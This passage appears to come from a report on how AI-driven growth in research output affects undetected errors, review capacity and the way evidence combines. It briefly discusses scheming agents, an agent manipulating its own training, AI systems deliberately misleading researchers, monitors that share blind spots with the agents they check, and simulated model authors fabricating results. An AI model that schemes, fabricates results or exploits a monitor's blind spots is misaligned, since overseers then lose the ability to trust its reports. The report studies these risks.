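The correlation between errors differs between groups of models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. This implies a correlation of about 0.2, at which no number of judges would provide more evidence than about five independent ones. Two models that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. This supports the institute's view that shared training makes AI errors more correlated. It is also a reason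 for caution about Anthropic's project on alignment failures, in which the monitor that approved the code ran on the same model as the agents that wrote it.

These voting tests involved labelling or comparing short texts, not reviewing papers, and checkers can be combined without a vote. Pooling their findings lets an editor act on an error that only one checker finds, which is why it still raised the catch rate from 71 to 93 percent in Litvak's test. However, pooling also collects every checker's false alarms. Requiring several checkers to agree would remove some false alarms, but it would also discard the errors that only one checker found.

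Human reviewers seem to differ from one another more than AI reviewers do. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21 percent of pairs, and two human reviewers did so in about 3 percent. One AI reviewer repeated 27 percent of a human reviewer's criticisms, almost the same share as another human reviewer would have. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI reviewer would therefore reduce the diversity of criticisms only slightly, but replacing all three would reduce it a lot.

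### What formal proofs guarantee

Formal proof checking catches every invalid step in a proof, as long as the checking program works correctly and the proof adds no unsupported assumptions. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem, its definitions and the proof in a language such as Lean. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the argument sounds, so training an AI system for human approval doesn't help a bad step pass.

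Formal checking is valuable here because the other methods are weak. The best AI checker in Nguyen and colleagues' test missed more than half of the small mathematical changes, and a search for counterexamples, like the one in the MathArena study, cannot detect a bad proof of a true theorem. With formal checking, people also don't have to check the steps themselves, however long the proof is.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that every bridge of a certain type is stable, but defines that type with two conditions that no bridge can meet at once. The theorem is then true because no bridge of that type exists to contradict it. Lean would accept a correct proof, but the engineer would have learned nothing about real bridges.

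A much harder case arose in September 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours to prove that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Later that month, mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report, partly to establish that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim. The exact wording matters because OpenAI's result is about fluids driven by an outside force. Even a valid proof of it would not settle the version without such a force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.

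A reviewer who trusts Lean can read only the statement and definitions and skip the proof steps, which may save most of the work. Checking the statement and definitions still requires judgement, and it is easy to get wrong because, as with any omission, nothing in the text shows that a necessary condition is missing.

Most research contains claims that no proof can cover. Lean cannot establish whether researchers collected their data as they described, or whether an experiment tested the right hypothesis. Bowkis and colleagues call proving a theorem a crisp task, which has clear criteria for success, and contrast it with fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks. For example, a safety assessment could rely on a correct, formally verified theorem about a simplified model of an AI system and still be wrong because the real system differs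 from the model.

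## How authors, reviewers and editors respond when papers become cheap

The formula for undetected errors treats the number of papers, the hours of review and how carefully reviewers work as fixed. All three may change when papers become easier to produce. Authors may submit more, reviewers may decline more requests, editors may reject more papers without review, and companies may use results that nobody has checked. Several recent models include these responses. Not all of them predict more undetected errors, and in some the main effect is that journals reject more papers.

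### Reviewers who offer less time

Achim's model of peer review has researchers, an editor and volunteer reviewers. Each researcher knows how good their own work is, but the editor can see only a paper's scope, meaning how ambitious and elaborate it is. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope, and tries to get as much verified knowledge as possible from the hours that reviewers offer. Verified knowledge is the expected scientific contribution that review establishes. Because this is a general-equilibrium model, each party's choices must be consistent with the others'. For example, reviewers decide how much time to offer based on how much the editor achieves with it.

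An editor can infer something about quality from a paper's scope, because ambitious papers take more effort and that effort is worth more to strong researchers, whose claims are more likely to survive review. The editor can therefore offer ambitious papers a more valuable review and expect mainly strong researchers to write them. This works only if a weak researcher does at least as well with the modest paper intended for them as with an ambitious one, a condition called a *screening constraint*. As a hypothetical example, suppose an ambitious paper would bring a weak researcher 3 more units of benefit than a modest one but require 4 more units of effort. The weak researcher then does better with the modest paper. If AI halves the effort of producing any paper, the extra effort falls to 2 units, and the weak researcher does better with the ambitious one.

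The editor can demand papers that are even more ambitious, but reviewers then have more to check. Achim proves that preserving a fixed advantage for ambitious papers this way eventually takes more reviewing hours than any budget allows. The editor can instead make ambitious papers less worth imitating by reviewing them less deeply, or make modest papers more rewarding by reviewing them more deeply. Strong research then gets too little scrutiny and weak research too much. Moving an hour of review from a weak paper to a strong one would establish more knowledge, but it would also encourage imitation.

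The *shadow value* of a constraint is how much more verified knowledge the editor could establish if the constraint were slightly looser. It is zero if weak researchers would not imitate strong ones even without the constraint, and positive if the editor is directing reviewers' time to the wrong papers to prevent imitation.

Past some level of technology, making papers easier to produce never increases the knowledge that a given number of review hours establishes, and may reduce it, even if the editor always chooses the best plan. The proof starts from the fact that, past this level, the only screening constraints that still matter are the ones that stop weak researchers from imitating strong ones. Imitation is harder with today's tools than with tomorrow's, so the best plan for tomorrow's tools would also work today and establish just as much knowledge. Today's best plan must therefore be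 at least as good as tomorrow's.

Reviewers can then deepen the loss by reviewing less. In the model, they offer time until the personal burden of another hour equals the value they place on what an average hour of reviewing achieves, so they offer fewer hours when an hour achieves less. Suppose that 10 percent more review time would produce about 5 percent more verified knowledge, and that the burden of another hour rises in proportion to the hours already given. If verified knowledge would have fallen by 3 percent with constant hours, reviewers cut their time by about 2 percent and the loss grows to about 4 percent.

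Achim's main theorem is that reviewer capacity and verified knowledge "weakly" decline as papers become easier to produce, meaning that they fall or stay level but never rise. In one version of the model, the editor first demands increasingly ambitious papers from strong researchers, then narrows the difference in how strong and weak researchers are treated, and finally treats both alike. After that, making papers even easier to produce changes nothing. In other versions, it remains efficient to review strong and weak research differently, so at least one screening constraint keeps a positive shadow value and the decline continues indefinitely.

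The result depends on the editor being unable to see a paper's quality. If the editor could see it, making papers easier to produce would never reduce reviewer capacity or verified knowledge, and might increase both. Achim also assumes that AI makes papers easier to write but not quicker to review. If reviewing also became faster, verified knowledge and the hours that reviewers offer would both increase. Better advance information about quality has the same effect, so AI checkers could offset the decline. The model is purely theoretical and does not estimate where the threshold lies or whether any field has passed it.

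Some evidence supports its assumptions. Achim cites a 2007 survey in which reviewers named a paper's likely contribution to its field as a main reason for agreeing to review it. He also cites a finding by Kusumegi and colleagues that sophisticated writing was associated with a better chance of publication in human-written manuscripts but a worse chance in AI-assisted ones. This shows that polished prose is no longer a reliable sign of quality, although polish is not the same as scope. However, the editors of *Organization Science* rejected many manuscripts with high AI scores at the first screening, so editors may still recognise a good deal of weak work.

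Verified knowledge also differs from the number of undetected errors. The model has a fixed number of researchers, and when papers become easier to produce, these researchers write more ambitious papers instead of more papers. In the version with an explicit checking process, a reviewer looks for decisive evidence that a claim is sound, which is never found for a false claim. Review can therefore fail to confirm a true result but cannot approve a false one. The loss is sound work that nobody confirms, and errors become a problem only if people rely on unconfirmed papers.

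If reviewers withdraw, the effect depends on how well review worked before. In the worked example's original field, where reviewers spend five hours on each paper, losing a fifth of the hours raises the number of undetected errors from 184 to 225. In the larger field, where they spend half an hour on each paper, the same loss raises it only from 905 to 923, because reviewers were already missing most of the errors.

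### Companies that do not wait for a check

In Achim's model, research goes through an editor before it counts as knowledge, but companies that use AI agents have no such editor. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time, experience, and how long people must wait to see whether something worked.

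Catalini and colleagues use the term "measurability gap" for the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify are safe to hand over to agents. This could explain why early commercial uses of AI included chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what the researchers call the "runaway risk zone", which includes many long tasks whose results people can judge only much later.

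Companies have an incentive to use unverified results, because they get the benefit while other people bear much of the cost if a result is wrong. As an invented example, suppose a result has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious error, which would cost 1,000 units in total, and the company would pay 200 of that. A check that always finds the error costs 30. The company's expected loss without the check is 10, so it does better by skipping it. The expected loss to everyone is 50, so the check would have been worth its cost. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that waits for a check may lose business to one that does not.

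The number of people who can verify work may also shrink. Experts learn their trade partly by doing routine work as juniors, and companies are automating that work. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI replaced work instead of assisting with it. Research could face a similar problem because early-career researchers do much of the peer review, though the study covers employment in general, not research training. Experts also reduce the need for their own work when they turn their knowledge into training data.

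This model most directly predicts an increase in undetected errors, because people rely on results before anyone has checked them. In the formula, output volume rises and coverage falls. The prediction assumes that verification remains limited by human time and that companies do not pay for most of the harm their errors cause. Rules that made them pay would make more checks worthwhile. In the example, a company that had to bear the full 1,000 units would buy the check.

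The assumption about human time is too strong for some kinds of error, since cheap AI systems already catch many of the errors planted in tests. Catalini and colleagues expect AI verification to create false confidence because the agent and its checker share blind spots, and measured correlations between models support this concern. But companies that ran cheap AI checks would still remove many errors outside those blind spots, as long as someone sorted out the false alarms.

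Catalini and colleagues describe ways to narrow the gap. Tools could condense an agent's behaviour into signals that experts can read quickly, and simulated practice could train new experts when junior jobs disappear. Developers could also design AI systems to behave cautiously when oversight weakens, which would limit the harm from undetected errors but wouldn't help anyone find them.

### Journals that reject more papers

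Academic journals can refuse to publish work that they have no time to check. Jiang (2025), in *Tenure Under Pressure*, simulated 30,000 business school researchers who submit papers to 100 journals over six years, the usual time before a decision on tenure (a permanent post). Each researcher writes an average of two papers a year. The journals have three tiers of prestige, and authors start at the top. If an editor rejects a paper without sending it to reviewers (a desk rejection), the author tries another journal in the same tier. After three desk rejections or one rejection by reviewers, the author moves down a tier.

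When submissions increase, editors in the simulation send a smaller share of papers to reviewers so that the number under review stays roughly constant. If a top journal normally desk-rejects 70 percent of papers and submissions double, it desk-rejects 85 percent. In general, if submissions are L times their original level and the original desk-rejection rate is p, the new rate is

1 − (1 − p)/L

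The table shows the results for researchers who keep writing two papers a year while AI-generated papers from elsewhere fill the journals' inboxes.

| Submissions compared with the baseline | Desk-rejection rate in the top, middle and bottom tiers | Average accepted papers per person in six years | Average in top-tier journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 70%, 50%, 30% | 4.55 | 1.56 |
| 2 times | 85%, 75%, 65% | 3.54 | 0.92 |
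| 3 times | 90%, 83%, 77% | 2.79 | 0.65 |
| 5 times | 94%, 90%, 86% | 1.95 | 0.40 |
| 10 times | 97%, 95%, 93% | 1.08 | 0.21 |

*Results of Jiang's simulation.*

In another scenario, a tenth of the researchers are early adopters who each use AI to write 20 papers a year. They average 35.3 accepted papers, while the others average 3.5. Both groups have about 29 percent of their papers accepted, down from 38 percent at the baseline. The early adopters get more papers accepted only because they submit ten times as many.

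Jiang acknowledges that much of the backlog and rejection in these results would disappear if journals accepted more papers in proportion to submissions, but expects the shortage of reviewers and journals' wish to remain exclusive to prevent this. The simulated journals do not keep their slots strictly fixed, however. In the scenario with early adopters, accepted papers rise 48 percent, from 136,350 to 201,273. Rejected authors immediately try other journals, which gives each paper more chances to get past an editor.

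Jiang's simulation is mainly about rejection, and most of the extra papers would never appear in a journal. In the simulation, editors take about nine days to make a first decision, however many papers arrive. It does not include the quality of papers or the errors in them. If each accepted paper had as many errors as before and got an equally good review, 48 percent more accepted papers would contain 48 percent more undetected errors.

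The simulation assumes that rejected papers have nowhere else to go, but Jiang recommends preprint servers and other outlets as a way to relieve the journals. If people relied on the rejected papers posted there, undetected errors in those papers would become a problem.

Rejection also creates more work for reviewers when authors resubmit. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) uses language models to simulate more than 40,000 researchers who choose topics, submit papers, review and apply for funding over several simulated years. When only the number of researchers grew, each active reviewer had 2.07 reviews, close to the baseline of 2.25, because the new authors also reviewed. When authors could resubmit rejected papers but the population did not grow, the load rose to 6.64. Stricter acceptance standards added another 14 percent, though the number of new papers hardly changed. Desk rejections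 spare reviewers this work, but editors must make them quickly and on limited information.

Higher output can also reduce the number of reviewers. In simulations with only university researchers, Jin and colleagues doubled the number of papers that each project could submit, and accepted output rose by 63 to 69 percent. But when grant money was fixed, the share of the original researchers still active after ten years fell from 39 to 24 percent. Researchers who run out of money leave the simulation and stop reviewing.

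### Reviewers who compete with authors

Some conferences now require authors to review papers. Under the ICLR conference's rules for 2027, anyone who submits three or more papers must review at least six, and only people with accepted papers at major conferences qualify as reviewers. This secures more reviews, but it also means authors judge work that competes with their own.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates the consequences. In its basic model, 500 agents in five research areas each write and review papers over 20 rounds. Four reviewers score each paper with some random error, and the conference accepts the top 27 percent. Li and colleagues adjusted the model to match public figures from NeurIPS and ICLR. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, for example, a second committee reached a different decision on 23 percent of papers, compared with 27 percent in the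 simulation. Authors fabricate results in 3.3 percent of the simulated submissions, and reviewers catch three quarters of these.

The agents choose whatever they expect will get the most of their papers accepted. They can sabotage a competitor by giving a score two levels too low, or collude with an ally by giving the top score. The organisers audit only 1 percent of dishonest reviews. For every 1 percent of reviews that are dishonest, collusion changes 4.4 percent of the list of accepted papers, and sabotage changes 0.7 percent. But sabotage reduces the correlation between scores and quality by 0.20, while collusion leaves it almost unchanged.

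Submission rules strongly affect how often reviewers sabotage competitors. When everyone may submit the same number of papers, reviewers sabotage 10 percent of the time, and the total value of accepted papers is 1.5 percent lower than if everyone were honest. When authors with higher past scores may submit more papers, reviewers sabotage 61 percent of the time and the loss is 13.5 percent. Under this second rule, a low score also limits how many papers a competitor can submit later.

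A larger conference can make collusion harder. If a conference assigns R reviewers at random from a pool of A people, and an author has m allies in the pool, the expected number of allies among a paper's reviewers is

E = R × m/(A − 1)

With four reviewers per paper, 19 allies and a pool of 10,000 people, E is only 0.0076. In the simulation, a group of 20 colluding authors then gets 0.24 percent of its papers accepted through collusion. A large pool no longer gives this protection if reviewers can ask for particular papers. When the conference grants 30 percent of the requests that allies make to review each other's work, the group gets 71 percent of its papers accepted through collusion, and enlarging the pool does not reduce that share.

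Li and colleagues imitated the surge in submissions by increasing the population from 500 to 2,000 agents under rules like ICLR's. The share of agents who qualified as reviewers fell from 74 to 55 percent before recovering to 68 percent. Established authors had an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points higher than newcomers with honest reviewing, and 2.7 points higher with both sabotage and collusion.

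These findings are mostly about who gets accepted. The conference always accepts 27 percent of papers, so the number of acceptances grows with submissions, and most new authors eventually become reviewers. Reviewers do not get less accurate when they are busy, so the findings leave out any effect of hurried reading. Li and colleagues do not report whether more fabricated papers escape detection during the surge. At the starting rates, about 0.8 percent of submissions are fabricated and go undetected. If this share and the number of papers per author stayed the same, four times as many authors would produce four times as many undetected fabricated papers.

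They also ran 90 smaller conferences in which language models made the decisions. Authors played by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fabricated fewer than 1 percent of their papers, and those played by Qwen3.7-Flash fabricated 51 to 56 percent. The game's instructions offered fabrication as an option, so these rates do not carry over to real research. But the difference suggests that the error rate in a field of AI authors could depend heavily on which models write the papers.

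### More errors or more rejections

Whether these models imply more undetected errors depends mainly on what happens to the papers that nobody has time to check. In Catalini and colleagues' model, companies use them anyway, so errors accumulate. In Jiang's, journals reject them, which harms authors most. In Achim's, sound results remain unconfirmed. All three outcomes could occur in the same field if journals rejected surplus papers, most readers ignored them, and a few companies used them.

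None of the four main models directly captures how peer review itself could get worse, but Achim mentions two other models that do. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, extra submissions strain reviewers and make them less accurate, which encourages authors to submit still more. Hakobyan shows how AI-written reports can displace real reviewing effort. Both effects would raise the miss rate among papers that had officially passed review.

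NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, more than half the number it received in 2020, so it clearly has more slots than it did then. It accepted about 25 percent of its 2025 submissions, close to the fixed share in Li and colleagues' simulation. Jiang's assumption may fit prestigious journals better than conferences.

The important figure for Achim's model is the total time people spend reviewing. The Silverchair data on review invitations show no sign that reviewers were withdrawing overall by 2024, but they end before the steepest growth in submissions and do not show how long each review took. A later fall in total hours would support the model, especially if reviewers said the papers were no longer worth their time. Conferences that require authors to review are a poor place to look for such a fall, because their reviewers are not volunteers.

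It would be harder to determine why review scores had become less informative. Conferences could repeat the 2021 experiment with two committees, but an increase in disagreement could result from sabotage, hurried reading or papers that have become harder to judge. Comparing scores from reviewers who compete with a paper's authors with scores from those who do not would help isolate sabotage. Randomly assigning some reviewers fewer papers would show how much of the disagreement comes from workload.

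To measure undetected errors directly, researchers would have to follow papers beyond the journal's decision. They could draw a random sample of accepted papers, rejected papers and unreviewed preprints, and record when others first relied on each one. Experts could then check every paper thoroughly. If most of the serious errors were in papers that nobody used, the surge would mainly be taking up authors' and editors' time. If many were in unreviewed papers that people had already relied on, the account by Catalini and colleagues would fit best. If most were in accepted papers, and errors were more common there than before the surge, the most likely explanation would be that reviewers were catching fewer errors or authors were making more.

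## When the number of errors matters and when only their share does

A surge in papers adds sound papers as well as undetected errors. In the worked example, undetected errors rose from 184 to 905 a year. Assuming no paper has more than one, sound papers rose from 816 to 9,095, and the chance of picking a flawed paper at random halved to 9 percent. By this measure, the literature improved.

An essay in the newsletter Experimental History goes further, arguing that bad papers barely matter in the long run. In what it calls a weak-link problem, such as food safety, the outcome depends on the worst items, because one bad product can kill. In a strong-link problem, such as music, the outcome depends on the best items, because people listen to what they like and ignore the rest. The essay treats science as a strong-link problem, since phlogiston and geocentrism disappeared while better theories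 survived. It estimates that peer review takes about 15,000 person-years of work each year, and objects that reviewers trying to keep out bad work also reject novel and risky work.

### Papers used one at a time

The objection is right when people use papers one at a time and a flawed paper does limited harm. Suppose a sound paper brings 1 unit of benefit and a flawed one does 5 units of harm. The literature in the worked example was worth 816 − 5 × 184 = −104 units a year before the surge, and 9,095 − 5 × 905 = 4,570 units after it. Readers gained a lot, even though they met many more errors.

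If a flawed paper does 20 units of harm, the same surge takes the total value from −2,864 to −9,005 units, even though the share of flawed papers halves. The total is the number of papers multiplied by their average value, and at this level of harm that average is negative unless fewer than about 5 percent of papers are flawed.

One reader of the essay replied that science is also an "average-level" problem, because people who apply research use many small findings, so their typical quality matters. The reader mentioned a doctor who complains that large uncertainties remain about some common drugs despite hundreds of papers on them. This is a good reply to the claim that only the best work counts, but it is about the share of flawed papers, not their number.

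Readers also don't pick papers at random. Scientific American's *Why Bad Science Is Sometimes More Appealing Than Good Science* describes a study in which researchers were found to cite nonreplicable studies more often than replicable ones. If readers were twice as likely to choose a flawed paper as a sound one, their chance of getting a flawed paper in the larger field would be 17 percent instead of 9.

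The number of errors matters more when people search for the most impressive result. In Anthropic's project on alignment failures, agents proposed between 44 and 221 training methods for each failure. Suppose each method has an independent 1 percent chance of an error that makes it look better than every method without such an error. A team that adopts the top-scoring method would be misled 36 percent of the time with 44 methods and 89 percent of the time with 221, even though the error rate is the same.

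### Chains and independent support

Many conclusions depend on several results. If a conclusion needs all of 100 results to be sound, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of an undetected error, the chance that all are sound is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. With ten results it would be 90 percent, and with 1,000 about 0.004 percent. For small error rates, this chance is close to exp(−x), where x is the expected number of errors among the results. A conclusion that needs ten times as many results therefore requires an error rate about ten times lower to have the same chance that all are sound.

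Long calculations are chains of this kind. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, looked at dosing errors in hospitals, where people try hard to get simple arithmetic right, and suggested one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess for risk analysts. At that rate, an analysis with 1,000 such calculations would also have a 37 percent chance of containing no mistake. They point out that different people often do different steps. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because a contractor's software used imperial units and NASA's expected metric ones.

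Now suppose that 100 results independently support the same claim, and any one sound result is enough to establish it. The support fails only if all 100 are wrong, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰⁰ at a 1 percent error rate. The expected number of errors is one, as in the chain of 100 results, but here a single error still leaves the claim established.

Few empirical results can establish a claim alone, so it is more realistic to assume that each adds some evidence. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that the chance that a finding is true depends partly on the ratio of true to false relationships that a field tests. In an invented example, a field tests 1,100 claims, of which 100 are true. Its tests confirm 80 percent of the true claims and 5 percent of the false ones. That gives 80 true findings and 50 false ones, so 62 percent of the findings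 are true. If an independent team then repeats the test on every finding, it confirms 64 true ones and two or three false ones, so 96 percent of the findings confirmed twice are true.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, make this case for replication. They also cite a survey of 166 links between genes and diseases that researchers had studied at least three times. Only six of the links replicated consistently.

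More studies of the same claim can also make matters worse. If ten teams each test all 1,100 claims and journals publish only the successes, 40 percent of the false claims get at least one positive result. Journals then publish about 400 false claims alongside 100 true ones. This is one reason Ioannidis expected findings to be less reliable in fields where many teams compete for significant results. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but call his proof partly circular because his model allows no study to provide more than modest evidence. Their criticism concerns how many findings are false and does not undermine the case for replication.

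Correlation between errors makes a chain of results more reliable and parallel support less reliable. If all 100 results are sound or wrong together, the chain holds 99 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. The claim with 100 supporting results fails 1 percent of the time instead of almost never.

The alignment plan that the UK AI Security Institute examined contains both structures. Many papers may support one overall safety assessment, but the assessments form a chain because each generation of agents helps assess the next. If each assessment had an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous agent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten generations would be 18 percent.

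### Evidence that shares an assumption

To illustrate the problem of combining papers, Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten studies that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the studies are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten might assume the same theory of what drives agents' behaviour. If that theory is wrong, all ten fail together, even if the researchers did each study carefully and reported its uncertainty correctly.

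Ord and colleagues give a formula for this situation. If X is the event that people fear and A means that the argument against it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report normally gives only P(X | A), the probability of the event if the report's argument is sound. For example, suppose the chance of scheming is 50 percent before anyone sees the ten papers, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming. Suppose also that after all ten have been read, there is still a 10 percent chance that the theory they share is wrong, in which case they provide no information.

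| Evidence | Probability that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|
| No papers | 50% |
| Ten papers, treated as independent | 0.002% |
| Ten papers that share one assumption | 5% |
| Twenty papers that share the same assumption | 5% |
| Twenty papers, ten on each of two independent assumptions | 0.5% |

*Illustrative figures. Each assumption has a 10 percent chance of being wrong.*

Another thousand papers that relied on the same theory would leave the probability at 5 percent. Testing the theory, or finding evidence that does not depend on it, would reduce the probability much further.

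The correction matters most for reports that estimate a very low risk. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the true figure is just over one in a million. They consider this chance of a flaw optimistic, since one statistical model estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted under close scrutiny. The same correction would hardly change the result of a report that puts the risk at 10 percent.

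Correlation reduces the value of more evidence here, just as it does in a vote among AI checkers that tend to miss the same errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the value of each additional dependent source can fall very rapidly.

Their calculation requires knowing the correlation. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, study decisions where each source is well understood but the relationship between sources is unknown. They look for the strategy that guarantees the highest payoff whatever the correlation. When there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, one such strategy is to use the best single source and ignore the others. Deciding whether to deploy an agent that is either scheming or not has this form. A developer that knew nothing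 about how its papers were related could therefore get no better guarantee from all of them than from the best one. This standard is extremely cautious, and real developers know something about how their evidence is connected.

Reviewers may still miss important connections. Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of these connections: agents that share training data or weights, human reviewers with the same biases, and research that uses the same methods and concepts. The connections are harder to find in a larger body of evidence because there are more pairs of papers to compare. The number of pairs rises from 45 for ten papers to 499,500 for 1,000 papers.

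Even comparing every pair of papers may not be enough, because errors in a group of papers can be related even when no two papers' errors are correlated. Suppose three papers support a claim, with four equally likely possibilities: only the first is wrong, only the second is wrong, only the third is wrong, or all three are wrong. Each paper then has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors in any two papers look independent. Someone who checked only the pairs would calculate a 12.5 percent chance that all three are wrong, but the actual chance is 25 percent.

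Correlations can also appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a new agent that learns to manipulate its own training. Every paper that had set this possibility aside would become unreliable at once. They mention a partial remedy, a Bayesian belief network, which is a diagram that records how the probability of each claim depends on others. It can prevent people from counting the same evidence twice, but only if whoever draws it knows about the connection. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the network, but if an agent chose the papers, people would have to trust its choice.

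### When false results enter faster than true ones

The share of false results can also rise over time, even if the checking stays equally good. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model an AI system that generates candidate results, keeps those a verifier accepts, and retrains on them. Some candidates are valid and new, some are valid but already known, and the rest are invalid. When duplicates within a batch are rare, more false results than new true ones enter the collection if

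false-acceptance rate × share of invalid candidates > true-acceptance rate × share of new valid candidates

As an invented example, suppose that 20 percent of candidates are invalid, 1 percent are new and valid, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of the new valid ones. The highest tolerable false-acceptance rate is then 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.2, or 4.5 percent. At that rate, the verifier would accept 90 new true results and 90 false ones out of 10,000 candidates. Keeping false results to a tenth of the new entries would require a false-acceptance rate of 0.5 percent.

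The limit becomes stricter as the system uses up the easy discoveries. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. The table shows the effect for a verifier that wrongly accepts 1 percent of invalid candidates.

| Share of candidates that are new and valid | Highest tolerable false-acceptance rate | New true results accepted | False results accepted | False share of new entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
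| 1% | 4.5% | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 2.25% | 45 | 20 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 0.45% | 9 | 20 | 69% |

*Illustrative figures for 10,000 candidates, of which 20 percent are invalid.*

These limits are hard to meet. The best AI checkers in the planted-error tests missed about 29 percent of errors, although missing one error in a paper is not quite the same as accepting an invalid result. Formal proof checking meets the limits because its false-acceptance rate is zero for the claim as formally stated.

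The number of candidates appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. Ten times as many candidates in the first row would give 900 true results and 200 false ones, and the false share would still be 18 percent. The larger set is no worse for someone who uses one result from it, but it is much worse for someone who needs every result in it to be right.

Volume can still affect the share of errors indirectly. In the model, every candidate gets an equally good check, but people with a fixed number of hours could not keep that up as volume grew. More candidates also use up the easy discoveries sooner. Avestimehr and colleagues show that if some valid results are much easier to find than others, following a power law with exponent α, the number of candidates needed to find D distinct results grows in proportion to D^α. With α = 2, 100 times as many candidates yield only ten times as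 many true results. They also yield 100 times as many false ones if the false-acceptance rate and the share of invalid candidates stay the same and false results do not repeat. A collection with 90 true results and 20 false ones would then grow to 900 true and 2,000 false.

Retraining may add to the problem, because a system that learns from a false result can produce more like it. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out correlated errors and delays in verification. It also treats discoveries as separate items, so it cannot show that any existing field has crossed the threshold.

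### Whether later work corrects the errors

Errors that every check misses may still be found later, when someone builds on the result and it fails. If errors stay in circulation for an average of ten years, the original field in the worked example, which adds 184 a year, will eventually have about 1,840 in circulation, and the larger field, which adds 905 a year, will have about 9,050. If AI checkers that reread old papers cut the average to two years, the larger field would have about 1,810, slightly fewer than the original field's 1,840.

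Heavy use does not guarantee quick correction. Ord and colleagues mention a search algorithm in the standard Java libraries that many programs used for nine years before anyone found a bug in it. The bug affected only very large lists, so ordinary use did not reveal it. Experimental History predicts that good ideas will win in the end but acknowledges that sorting them out can take longer than a human lifetime.

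Correction also works better in some fields than in others. Bowkis and colleagues contrast physics, where hypotheses are often easy to test, with psychology, where they are harder to verify. They warn that most alignment research could be wrong at any given time without researchers being able to tell. Waiting for later work to expose mistakes is risky when a developer may act on a safety assessment before then.

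In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith compares alignment with other sciences. Some research has a clear numerical target, such as a lower prediction error for a language model. "Normal science", such as biology or physics, requires more interpretation, but experiments and mathematics constrain it. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can do little but think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

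He counts empirical alignment research as normal science, and it has some advantages over biology because researchers can examine and alter AI models directly and run experiments at computer speed. But a safety assessment has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement, which he considers partly conceptual work. Mistakes in research to make AI more capable are also easier to recover from, because if a training run fails, the developer can try again. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that revenue eventually shows whether capabilities research worked, whereas people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgement.

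Carlsmith sees a way to learn from mistakes safely when people can judge an AI system's work on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones. They can train it on easy tasks, check whether it stays reliable on medium ones, and use the result to estimate how it will behave on hard ones. Researchers can then try again many times at low stakes, provided that the system isn't deliberately misleading them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test alignment methods on today's weaker models, where misbehaviour is often easy to catch, but they doubt that the methods will keep working on systems more capable than people. An error that appears only in those systems, like a bug that affects only very large lists, could go undetected in every earlier test.

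## Limiting how much enters review

Repositories, journals and conferences can also reduce undetected errors by letting fewer papers in. Several now do so with bans, quotas and fees, and theorists have proposed a lottery. These measures don't require anyone to find a mistake, but they also turn away sound papers.

In the worked example, with 10,000 papers, 0.1 errors per paper and 5,000 review hours, 905 errors go undetected. If the field turned away half the papers at random, reviewers could spend an hour instead of half an hour on each of the others, and 409 errors would go undetected. The number more than halves because reviewers would also miss a smaller share of the errors in the papers they review. But if no paper has more than one error, the field would also turn away 4,500 sound papers, about nine for each undetected error it avoided.

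A rule that excludes the worse papers does better. If the excluded half averaged 0.15 errors per paper and the accepted half 0.05, only 205 errors would go undetected, but the field would still turn away 4,250 sound papers.

### arXiv's new rules

arXiv tightened its rules four times between October 2025 and October 2026. First, it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. According to The Decoder, arXiv did not consider this a new rule, because it had never officially accepted such papers and moderators had let them in at their own discretion. The change did not affect ordinary research papers. It ensures that somebody has reviewed each of these articles, but it gives the work to journals and conferences, which are short of reviewers themselves.

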